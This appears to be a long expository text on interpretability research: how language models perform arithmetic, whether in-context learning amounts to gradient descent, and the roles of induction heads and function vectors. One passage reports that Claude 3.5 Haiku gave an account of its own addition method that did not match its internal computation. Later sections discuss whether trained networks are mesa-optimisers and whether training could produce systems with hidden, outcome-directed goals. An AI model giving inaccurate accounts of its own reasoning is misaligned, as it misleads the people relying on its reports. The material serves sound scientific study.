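Language models learn arithmetic from general text, so they may not learn it as neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in four models: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations, with single-token answers. The team kept only the problems that the model answered correctly.

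They found the circuit by replacing one component's activations at a time with those from a different arithmetic problem. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. A probe could read the answer reliably only at the final position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

The team then replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages. They scored the result by the correct answer's logit relative to the highest logit, scaled so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with every component averaged gets 0. The circuit's average score was 0.96. Patching single neurons showed that in the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic. Each operation used a different set of neurons, about 45% of which were unique to it.

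Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others respond to results divisible by 8, to particular digits, or to two identical numbers. A subtraction neuron of this last kind raises the score of 0. In division, some neurons raise the scores of a few unrelated results. The team distinguished direct heuristics, which raise the scores of matching answers, from indirect ones, which respond to one of the two input numbers and pass the information to later layers.

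They automatically labelled a neuron with a rule if the sums that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with those the rule would predict. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed some rule. The labels are approximate, so a neuron that responded to numbers from 105 to 205 would be labelled "100 to 200".

The sum 182 + 82 = 264 shows how such rules can combine. Two neurons in the last layer of Llama3-8B favour results between 240 and 270 and results ending in 64. An earlier neuron responds to input numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5, as 182 and 82 both do. A later neuron could use this to favour results that leave 4. With made-up strengths for the three rules, the scores might be:

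| Candidate | Between 240 and 270 | Ends in 64 | Leaves 4 when divided by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **264** | 2 | 2 | 1 | **5** |
| 164 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 254 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 263 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each rule alone allows other numbers, but only 264 satisfies them all. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a bag of heuristics, and Sodium's hypothesis extends the idea to everything a network computes.

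Two ablation experiments supported the idea. In the first, the team removed all the neurons labelled with a given rule. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that matched the rule and by less on other sums. In the second, for each sum, the team removed neurons whose rules applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

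In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had, on average, more neurons whose rules matched the problem, so the model's errors did not come from a lack of rules. But those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less in total, either because they responded weakly or because they raised the scores of wrong numbers.

The team also examined saved versions of Pythia from different points in training and found that the final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually, with no sudden switch like the one in the modular network. In earlier versions, the neurons that would survive to the end already accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. But the earliest version they examined could already do arithmetic fairly well, so a switch may have happened before then.

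These experiments show that the neurons matter for the sums their labels describe, but not that the neurons work separately. A neuron that responds whenever a sum falls between 240 and 270 must receive information about both numbers and, in effect, add them roughly. Calling it a "heuristic" describes when it is active but doesn't explain how the model produced that response.

### Two paths to 95

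Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. To interpret a feature, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for a rough range appears as a broad band, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid of points.

The graph has two main paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

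The second path works like a memorised addition table for single digits. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. Instead, the rough path estimates the sum accurately enough to rule out 85 and 105.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the textbook method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

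The same features can also serve as a step in a longer calculation. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for adding 4 and 5 push the model towards answering 9. But when other features represent that a multiplication follows, the model uses the sum to compute 27. Together with the reuse in citations and tables described earlier, this suggests that the model can apply the same component fairly widely, even though it consists of a lookup table and an estimate.

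### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a close relative of Llama3-8B add with a version of the Clock. This looks like the opposite of what Nikankin and colleagues concluded, although both groups studied similar models.

They began with how the models represent numbers. A number's activation vector fits a combination of a straight line and four circles. Larger numbers lie further along the line, and numbers repeat around the circles every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that moves around a circle while advancing along a line traces a helix, so they call the structure a generalised helix. For the number 27, the circle of period 2 encodes that it is odd, and the circle of period 10 encodes that it ends in 7. The line and the circle of period 100 give its approximate size.

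To test whether GPT-J uses this helical structure, researchers ran it on one sum and patched in the representation of a number from another. Patching in the real activations raised the logit of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34. An approximation built from the helix, with only nine quantities, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix therefore keeps most of the information that GPT-J uses for addition. It did worse than the statistical summary on division, multiplication and a simple equation.

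In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers being added to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. The researchers couldn't find the central step of the Clock algorithm, in which the network multiplies sines and cosines to combine two angles, so they infer it from its inputs and outputs. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and the researchers accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

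### Are these rival accounts?

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts studies that found heuristics with studies that found structured algorithms, and calls a unified understanding an open problem. But much of the disagreement disappears when we look at individual neurons, because the same neuron can fit both descriptions. A neuron that responds to 2, 7, 12 and 17 fits both the rule "leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5" and a wave with a period of 5. A neuron that responds to results between 240 and 270 fits a rule about size, but it could also be responding to the line or a slow wave. In Claude, the last-digit path corresponds to a circle of period 10, and the rough path corresponds to the line.

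Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons are coordinated. If the neurons act independently, each one raises the scores of some answers, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest score. If they carry out an algorithm, the neurons with a given period should jointly compute the sum modulo that period, whatever the numbers are or stand for.

Periodic patterns alone don't settle this question. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word representations and even in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a linear probe could read a number's last digit well from the transformer and not at all from the LSTM. The patching results in GPT-J are therefore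 much better evidence for the helix than the periodic pattern is.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues provide the best evidence of coordination. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could have moved six steps around it.

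Patching showed this in both directions. When the researchers moved the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the result from a question about months into an ordinary addition, the model gave the numerical sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too large) and never named a month. When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, it had often still computed the right sum. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, it could reach 30 but fail to convert that to June.

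Most of the adding takes place in 28 neurons in one MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons. The model uses them for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the model works out what time it is four hours after 18:00, the neurons' contributions in each group that the researchers plotted add up to an arrow pointing at the position of 22 on that group's circle. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two made the model more likely to pick a neighbouring number. Each neuron follows a heuristic of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe, but together the heuristics compute a sum, so the mechanism is an algorithm in a fairly strong sense.

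The algorithm Feucht and colleagues describe is still limited. The model answered most questions about weekdays, months and hours correctly, but it could not do modular arithmetic when asked directly with a modulus of 7, 12 or 24. Steering it to a different sum required making the periodic signals ten times stronger than usual, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry information about the answer. Feucht and colleagues also examined only one model, and older models may rely much more on partial rules. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used numbers below 100, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which went up to 300. The prompts also differed, but a general method should have lost less accuracy.

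*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that in three Llama models, many of the same heuristic neurons matter whether a problem is written as plain arithmetic, Python code or a word problem. Accuracy still varied by format. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in plain arithmetic and 65% in word problems. The team took problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

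The paper concludes that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. That fits the results, but the copied activations may already contain the answer by this stage, so the experiment can't show where the failed run went wrong. It does show that the model represents answers the same way across formats.

How a model splits numbers into tokens probably affects which method it learns. Fu and colleagues trained small models on addition alone. When a sum spanned several tokens, the models had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and they learned circular representations. When the whole sum fitted in one token, several strategies worked, and which one a model learned depended on training details. Most of the studies above used single-token answers, where the pressure to learn a general method is weakest.

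*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes an account by Wen and colleagues of how models add numbers with about ten digits. In their account, the mistakes tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. A general procedure running on slightly imprecise numbers would often fail this way, but there is little reason to expect such errors from a loose collection of rules.

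## Is in-context learning an optimiser running inside the model?

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If a prompt reads "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a good language model continues with "pain", although the prompt never mentions French. Because the weights stay fixed, the activations must hold whatever the model learns from the examples.

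One explanation is that the network runs its own gradient descent during the forward pass. It would fit a small temporary model to the examples, use it to make a prediction and then discard it. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues studied this idea in 2022 in networks trained specifically to learn from examples, then tested it in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) on transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence. If the explanation is right, some transformers are mesa-optimisers in a fairly literal sense, since gradient descent is the standard example of an optimiser.

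### One step of gradient descent in one attention layer

The sequences in this work consist of vectors, not words. Write s_t for the vector at position t. The temporary model is a matrix Φ that predicts each vector from the one before it, so its prediction for s_{t+1} is Φ s_t. Its error on the sequence so far is

L(Φ) = Σ ½‖s_{t+1} − Φ s_t‖²

where the sum covers every pair of neighbours that the network has already seen. Gradient descent starts from some Φ and moves it a little in the direction that reduces L fastest. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single attention layer with the right weights performs exactly one such step.

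Single numbers are enough to show how. Suppose a network has seen that 1 leads to 2 and that 2 leads to 4, and must now predict what 3 leads to. Φ is then just a number, and the best choice is 2, because every output is double its input. The error is

L(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4 − 2Φ)²

and its slope is −(2 − Φ)·1 − (4 − 2Φ)·2, which equals −10 at Φ = 0. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a step size and subtracts the result from Φ. With a step size of 0.1, Φ moves from 0 to 1, and the prediction for 3 is 1 × 3 = 3.

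An attention layer can reach the same 3 without ever writing down Φ. Let the query be the current input, 3. Let the keys be the earlier inputs, 1 and 2, and let the values, the information that attention copies, be the numbers that followed them, 2 and 4. The layer multiplies each key by the query to get a score, multiplies each value by its score and adds up the results. If its weights also include a factor of 0.1, the output is

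0.1 · (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.1 · (6 + 24) = 3

The two methods agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent combines the pairs into Φ first and then multiplies by 3, while attention multiplies by 3 first. For vectors, with step size η and a start at Φ = 0, the identity is

(η Σ s_{i+1} s_iᵀ) s_t = η Σ s_{i+1} (s_i · s_t)

with gradient descent on the left and attention on the right. If Φ starts somewhere else, the layer must also subtract the starting model's prediction from each value, and suitable weights can do that too.

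The construction assumes linear attention, which leaves the scores as they are. Most transformers instead pass the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The construction also assumes that each position already holds both its own vector and the previous one, because otherwise the layer couldn't match each value to its key.

A second step of gradient descent takes Φ from 1 to 1.5, and a third takes it to 1.75, so each step halves the distance to 2. A deeper transformer of this kind cannot simply run one such step per layer, because it reads from left to right and each earlier position has access to less of the sequence than the current one. The intermediate predictions at those positions come from poorer fits, and the next layer would mix errors from all of them. The resulting algorithm is biased and probably slower than ordinary gradient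 descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues therefore designed a different algorithm for deeper networks. In the example, gradient descent needs many steps only because the step size of 0.1 is too small. A step size of 1 divided by the sum of the squared inputs, or 1/(1² + 2²) = 0.2, would take Φ to 2 in one step. But no fixed step size suits every context. If the pairs were 2→4 and 4→8, a step size of 0.1 would overshoot and take Φ to 4. In the new algorithm, the earlier layers rescale the current input to suit the context, and the last layer then takes a single step. In the original example, the earlier layers would turn 3 into 3/5 = 0.6 gradually, through values such as 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The last layer, which no longer multiplies by 0.1, would then compute (2·1 + 4·2) · 0.6 = 6, the right answer. This rescaling is a form of preconditioning, a standard way to speed up gradient descent. With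 enough layers, the result approaches the best fit, apart from the effect of a small penalty that discourages large values of Φ.

### What the trained networks learned

These designs prove only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, the team trained transformers on synthetic sequences. In the basic version, a random matrix turned each vector into the next, with a little noise added. Each sequence used a new matrix, so the network had to infer it from context and could not rely on memorised ones. In one harder version the network saw only part of the underlying vector, and in another a nonlinear function helped generate the sequence.

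The evidence is clearest for a single layer of linear attention that received its inputs already paired. After training, its weights almost exactly followed the pattern of the construction, and its error matched that of one gradient descent step with the best step size and starting Φ. In deeper linear networks, the weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each head with almost no loss of accuracy. The formula these numbers define is hard to interpret as an optimiser, so the team trained probes for the next vector and the rescaled input. The probes decoded both more accurately in later layers and with longer contexts, as the multi-layer design predicts.

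The team then trained complete transformers, with softmax and MLPs, on unpaired inputs, and the networks learned to pair them. In a seven-layer network, a probe on the first layer's output at position 50 could recover the vector from position 49 almost perfectly. That layer attended to the current and previous positions regardless of the data. Von Oswald and colleagues call this token binding, and it gives later layers a set of input–output pairs to fit. When each input contained only part of the underlying vector, the first layer collected about four earlier observations. This fits the theory, because several partial observations can substitute for a complete one.

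Token binding is also the first half of an induction head, which finds an earlier match for the current token and copies what followed. Copying would give different answers from a linear fit. Given 1→2, 2→4 and the input 3, an induction head would attend mostly to the input 2 and answer about 4, while the best linear fit gives 6. This copying depends on softmax, which concentrates attention on the closest match. The team replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the vectors had enough dimensions, this hardly affected predictions except at the first layer. Copying is therefore unlikely to be the main mechanism on these tasks.

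The complete transformers also improved with longer sequences at the rate the theory predicts. The error of a three-layer network fell almost exactly like that of three steps of the designed algorithm, and a seven-layer network matched seven steps. The team had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the networks. They also built a new type of attention layer that computes the best fit directly. A network with one ordinary attention layer followed by one of the new layers beat every other model they tried, and ordinary transformers came closer to its performance as they got deeper.

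Matching error curves are much weaker evidence than matching weights. *Gradient descent in activation space*, a LessWrong critique of the group's 2022 paper, points out that two models can have the same error, and even make the same predictions, while running different algorithms. The 2022 paper included a stricter test, which compared how the outputs of a network and of gradient descent respond to small changes in the input. A one-layer linear network matched perfectly. Networks with softmax or MLPs came close in some cases but didn't fully match. Deeper linear networks matched only a modified algorithm called GD++, which also transforms the input data. The critique objects that GD++ has extra settings the researchers could adjust until it fitted. The later design partly answers this objection by giving a principled reason for transforming the inputs, but the evidence for complete transformers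 still comes mainly from probes and error curves.

### Reuse on a task the networks never trained for

Von Oswald and colleagues trained the networks to continue sequences, then tested them on ordinary regression problems, which the training had not included. The prompt alternated between inputs and answers, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and ended with a new input. The networks' error fell as the number of examples grew. They could also learn a second relation when its examples followed those of the first.

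The networks' error rose slightly over the first few examples before it began to fall. Token binding explains the rise, because it pairs all neighbouring tokens, including each answer and the unrelated input that follows it. In the prompt 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, for example, the real pairs are 1→2 and 2→4, but the network would also fit the false pairs 2→2 and 4→3, and the best value of Φ would drop from 2 to 1.04. Accuracy improved considerably when the team put a specially trained separator token between examples.

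Large language models show a similar early rise in error, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest that false pairs may be one cause. However, a standard least-squares program produces the same rise when given the same false pairs. The rise is good evidence that the networks fit neighbouring pairs, but it doesn't show that they use gradient descent to do so.

These networks are very different from a language model working on the French example. The LessWrong critique argues that a language model has already learned facts such as the capital of Germany, and that the examples in a prompt mainly indicate which question to answer. In the synthetic tasks, the question is already clear. It is also unclear how a list of words and translations would become a problem that gradient descent could solve. After tests on pretrained language models, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (*Do pretrained Transformers Learn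 In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, 2023) question whether the link holds there. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*) found that even untrained models score comparably to trained ones on measures of similarity to gradient descent.

### When does training produce gradient descent?

For the simplest networks, proofs can replace some of these experiments. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient descent step on a standard linear regression task. But training might never reach the best weights.

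In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied what one layer of linear attention learns in training. In their training sequences, every step multiplies each coordinate of the vector by its own fixed complex number of size 1, which changes the coordinate's direction but not its size. They found a condition on the first vector under which training converges to a layer that performs exactly one step of gradient descent on L, starting from Φ = 0. The condition holds, for example, when the first vector's coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The proof assumes that the weights start in a convenient pattern, but simulations with random starting weights gave similar results.

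The optimiser that training finds can be a very bad one. With normally distributed first vectors, its prediction averages only a fifth of the correct value, however long the context is. The cause is again the fixed step size. If a coordinate starts at x, one step multiplies the correct prediction by roughly the step size times x², so the ideal step size is 1/x². A single layer has to use the same step size for every sequence. For long training sequences, the value that training settles on is

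E[x⁴] / E[x⁶]

where E means the average over all sequences. High powers give large numbers most of the influence, so the step is too small for typical sequences. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the two averages are 3σ⁴ and 15σ⁶, which makes the step size 1/(5σ²). Since x² averages σ², the prediction averages a fifth of what it should be. The layer does succeed on some unusual data, such as first vectors with a single nonzero coordinate that always has the same size. One step size then suits every sequence.

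When the condition on the first vector doesn't hold, the layer may not learn gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues proved this for sequences that always begin with a vector of ones. In their simulations, the layer instead learned something like preconditioned gradient descent. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reached a related result for networks trained on random regression problems.

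Deeper transformers may be even further from plain gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found that predictions improve from layer to layer faster than gradient descent would allow. Gradient descent shrinks the remaining error by a roughly constant factor at each step (a half in the example above), while second-order methods speed up as they approach the answer. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proves that a transformer could instead update a ridge regression solution (a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients) one example at a time. The evidence that small transformers learn to fit a model to their context is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do it by gradient descent.

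### Does a fixed objective make an optimiser?

Early readers of the 2022 paper disagreed about whether to call its networks optimisers. The LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, which summarises the paper, quotes two of them. One, davidad, called the paper "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The other, nostalgebraist, thought that calling such a network an optimiser was vacuous.

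Nostalgebraist distinguished between a program that can work out the derivative of any function and one that computes a particular function that happens to be the derivative of something. An attention layer in these experiments is the second kind. It multiplies keys, queries and values, which happens to be the calculation that gradient descent requires for squared error. If the goal were instead to reduce the absolute error, which in the example is |2 − Φ| + |4 − 2Φ|, the slope at Φ = 0 would be −3 rather than −10, and one step of size 0.1 would take Φ to 0.3. The layer can't switch from one kind of error to the other, and a separate layer built for absolute error would be just as fixed.

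nostalgebraist argued that if an optimiser need not be able to change its objective, then every program is an optimiser, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. The comparison is only partly fair here, because squared error is a standard measure that von Oswald and colleagues chose in advance, and it led them to correct predictions about token binding and about how accuracy would improve with context. Saying that the network reduces squared error on its context is therefore informative, even if it leaves open whether the network contains anything that should be called an objective.

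Another participant defended davidad's usage by quoting the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, which requires search and an explicitly represented objective but not retargetability. Nostalgebraist replied that the networks do not meet this definition either, because they do not explicitly represent an objective.

I think that reply is right about the objective, but search is harder to settle. The layer never calculates or stores a description of L(Φ). It only computes the gradient step for squared error. It also doesn't compare options, since it goes straight from Φ = 0 to Φ = 1. But ordinary gradient descent also follows the slope without comparing candidates, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimiser. Plenty of statistical software also has squared error written into its code, and people still say that it minimises squared error.

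The context does redirect the network in one respect, because it supplies the pairs to fit. If the stored answers changed from 2 and 4 to 5 and 10, the best prediction for 3 would change from 6 to 15, and the prediction of a network that runs this algorithm should change with it. In this way, the network resembles the camera program in the charger example. The network can fit any linear relation, but it always measures the fit by squared error.

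The post's author came to agree that it makes sense to think of an optimiser as a retargetable search process, but asked what would count as retargeting. In one hypothetical case, the prompt determines whether a transformer performs gradient descent on squared error, absolute error or the largest single error. In another, no prompt can switch between them, but changing one number inside the network can. The author suspected that there is no clear cutoff for how much of a circuit someone could change before it became a new circuit, just as there is none for words like "agent".

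Even without a cutoff, the one-layer network is clearly a poor candidate for an internal optimiser. The same weights make it reduce squared error and carry out the step, so nobody can change the objective without changing the rest of the computation. A network would be a much better candidate if one stored number determined which type of error it reduced, while the same layers still paired tokens and fitted them.

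### Fitting the context and changing the world

Other commenters cared more about what the network optimises than about the word "optimiser". One argued that the worry about mesa-optimisers is mostly about systems that evaluate the real-world consequences of their outputs. A network that looks for the x that minimises (x² − 2)² is an optimiser, but not an alarming one. Another replied that if only power-seeking systems counted as optimisers, the gradient descent that trains neural networks wouldn't be one. These positions are compatible, since a system can be an optimiser without having a worrying objective.

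The objective L(Φ) adds up errors only on pairs already in the context, which the network's outputs cannot change. Suppose the sequence is a record of daily temperatures. The network adjusts Φ to fit those temperatures, but L is no lower if tomorrow turns out warm, or even if tomorrow's temperature matches the forecast. A system with a goal about the world would instead choose outputs for their effects on what happens next. The model fitted in context is also temporary, because the network returns to the same starting Φ for each new sequence.

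One commenter thought that the results still matter for arguments about AI systems with hidden goals. Some people had doubted that an internal optimiser was efficient enough for training to produce one, and these networks suggest that it can be. They don't show whether training would favour an optimiser that works towards particular outcomes over one that only fits data. The commenter predicted that researchers would find outcome-directed optimisers in Decision Transformers, which learn to choose actions that lead to a requested reward, but knew of no such finding at the time.

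## Which mechanisms carry in-context learning in trained language models?

The networks in the regression experiments were trained almost solely to learn from context. Ordinary language models train on web pages, books and code, and their ability to learn from examples in a prompt is a by-product. Researchers have tested whether gradient descent also describes in-context learning in these models. They have also searched for the attention heads that the models rely on for few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples followed by a new case.

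### Gradient descent on real models

Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, up to eight solved examples of a task, such as sorting news stories by topic, and asked it questions. They then trained the model on the same examples by gradient descent and asked it the same questions with no examples in the prompt. If in-context learning amounts to gradient descent, the two procedures should produce similar answers.

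The ten most likely tokens under in-context learning and under gradient descent overlapped less than the top tokens from two prompts that had the same examples in a different order. Gradient descent also learned more slowly. The model got 42% of questions right after training on eight news examples, and only 69% after training on 512.

Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. But the model's in-context predictions varied a good deal across ten orderings of the same eight examples. Versions of gradient descent that process a few examples at a time do depend on order, but much less than the model's predictions did.

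This is strong evidence that a prompt doesn't work like fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against the designs in the previous section, which fit only a small temporary model. A deep transformer that approximated gradient steps would also be somewhat sensitive to order, because it processes the prompt from left to right. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate a small internal model by training one set of weights in a single layer and found a similar gap, but they could not search everywhere such a model might be.

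The best evidence for the fine-tuning view was a 2023 report by Dai and colleagues that examples in a prompt change a model's attention outputs in much the same direction as fine-tuning does. But Deutch and colleagues found that untrained models scored about as well on the similarity measure, and that the measure itself was flawed. It scaled every vector to length 1 before subtracting the original from the changed version. Suppose the prompt and the fine-tuning each add an unrelated random vector that doubles the original's length. Scaling back to length 1 then halves the original component in both results, so both changes appear to include the same step away from the original. The measure gives a similarity of 0.25 when the true figure is 0.

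Fine-tuning also adjusts early layers using error signals from later ones, but a forward pass has no such signals. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only that layer's output. With the scaling flaw removed, average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Copying what came next

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed a simpler mechanism. Suppose that a prompt contains the random words "plum gate frog plum". An induction circuit predicts "gate" in three steps:

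1. In an early layer, a previous token head copies information from each position to the one after it. The vector at "gate" now encodes both "gate" and "preceded by plum".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "plum" forms a query for positions preceded by "plum". The key at "gate" matches.
3. The induction head attends to "gate" and copies it to the output, which raises its logit.

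Once the model has written "gate", the same steps produce "frog". The circuit needs two layers, and Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models. The circuit works for any tokens, even in random sequences that never appeared in training, so it is a small general algorithm rather than a table of memorised phrases.

The team followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early, during a short period when the models became much better at using context. When the team changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, the improvement shifted to the same time. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, but the team suggested that looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning there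 too.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out one way to loosen the match. They proved that a two-layer circuit can compare the last few tokens with every earlier stretch of text and give each stretch the weight

exp(sum of βᵢ over the positions i that match)

where βᵢ sets how much a match at position i counts. Suppose that the last two tokens are "in the" and both βs are 2. An earlier "in the garden" gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and "on the table" gets e², or about 7. The circuit therefore favours "garden" without ruling out "table". With very large βs, only exact matches count. Partial matches are useful because long exact matches are rare. Small transformers that the team trained developed the attention patterns that the proof predicts.

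### Vectors that carry a task

Copying alone can't complete the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:". An induction head at the last colon would attend to the words that followed the earlier colons and copy "mer" or "chien", but the correct answer, the French word "pain", isn't in the prompt.

In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues described a mechanism that could supply it, at about the same time as another group. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, explain the method. To study antonyms, for example, researchers run a model on many prompts made of antonym pairs and average each attention head's output. They then shuffle the answers within the prompts, so that the pairs no longer show a pattern, and patch in one head's average. The head's score is

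P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, with head patched) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

A high score means that the rest of the model uses the head's output to determine which task to do. The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is a function vector. When researchers add it to the residual stream, the model gives antonyms without any examples in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of heads of each kind had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the top function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on function vector scores. Ablating one group could therefore damage the other mechanism, so the team repeated the ablations while leaving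 the top heads of the other kind intact.

With this precaution, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still lowered it a lot, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

Crosbie and Shutova had reached the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. When they removed a small share of the induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to nearly random, and the models benefited little from examples on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt argue that studies like this one attributed to induction heads effects that came from heads that act as both induction heads and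 function vector heads.

Which heads matter most also depends on how in-context learning is defined. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This is plausible because long documents repeat many names and phrases, but translating a new word from two examples is a different problem.

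Induction heads and function vector heads may still be related. Many function vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

### Induction heads that use context

When a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a basic induction head at the next "San" attends to "Antonio" and "Francisco" about equally. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that do better.

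Three Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, learned to predict two kinds of sequence from the prompt alone. Both kinds were built from chunks that put the same few random tokens in different fixed orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The simpler sequences joined these chunks at random, while the harder ones also arranged the chunks in fixed orders. The token after "c" is "a" in "b c a" but "b" in "c b a", so predicting it requires identifying the current chunk.

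In each model, some induction heads in later layers learned during the prompt to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers attended to successors indiscriminately. When the team set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models' performance fell to chance and the largest model's dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of other heads had little effect.

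The later heads depend on earlier ones that collect information about preceding tokens. A probe on the outputs of several of these earlier heads classified whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one with over 90% accuracy. When the team removed one such head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right chunk.

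These results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, because the sequences consist entirely of repetition. Saanum and colleagues also doubt that the circuit can solve puzzles that require an abstract rule.

### Does the task vector stay the same when the format changes?

If a function vector represents "give the opposite" in general, it should be similar whether the examples are in English or French, and whether they are open-ended or multiple-choice questions. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this for seven relations in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal, meaning their directions had almost no similarity.

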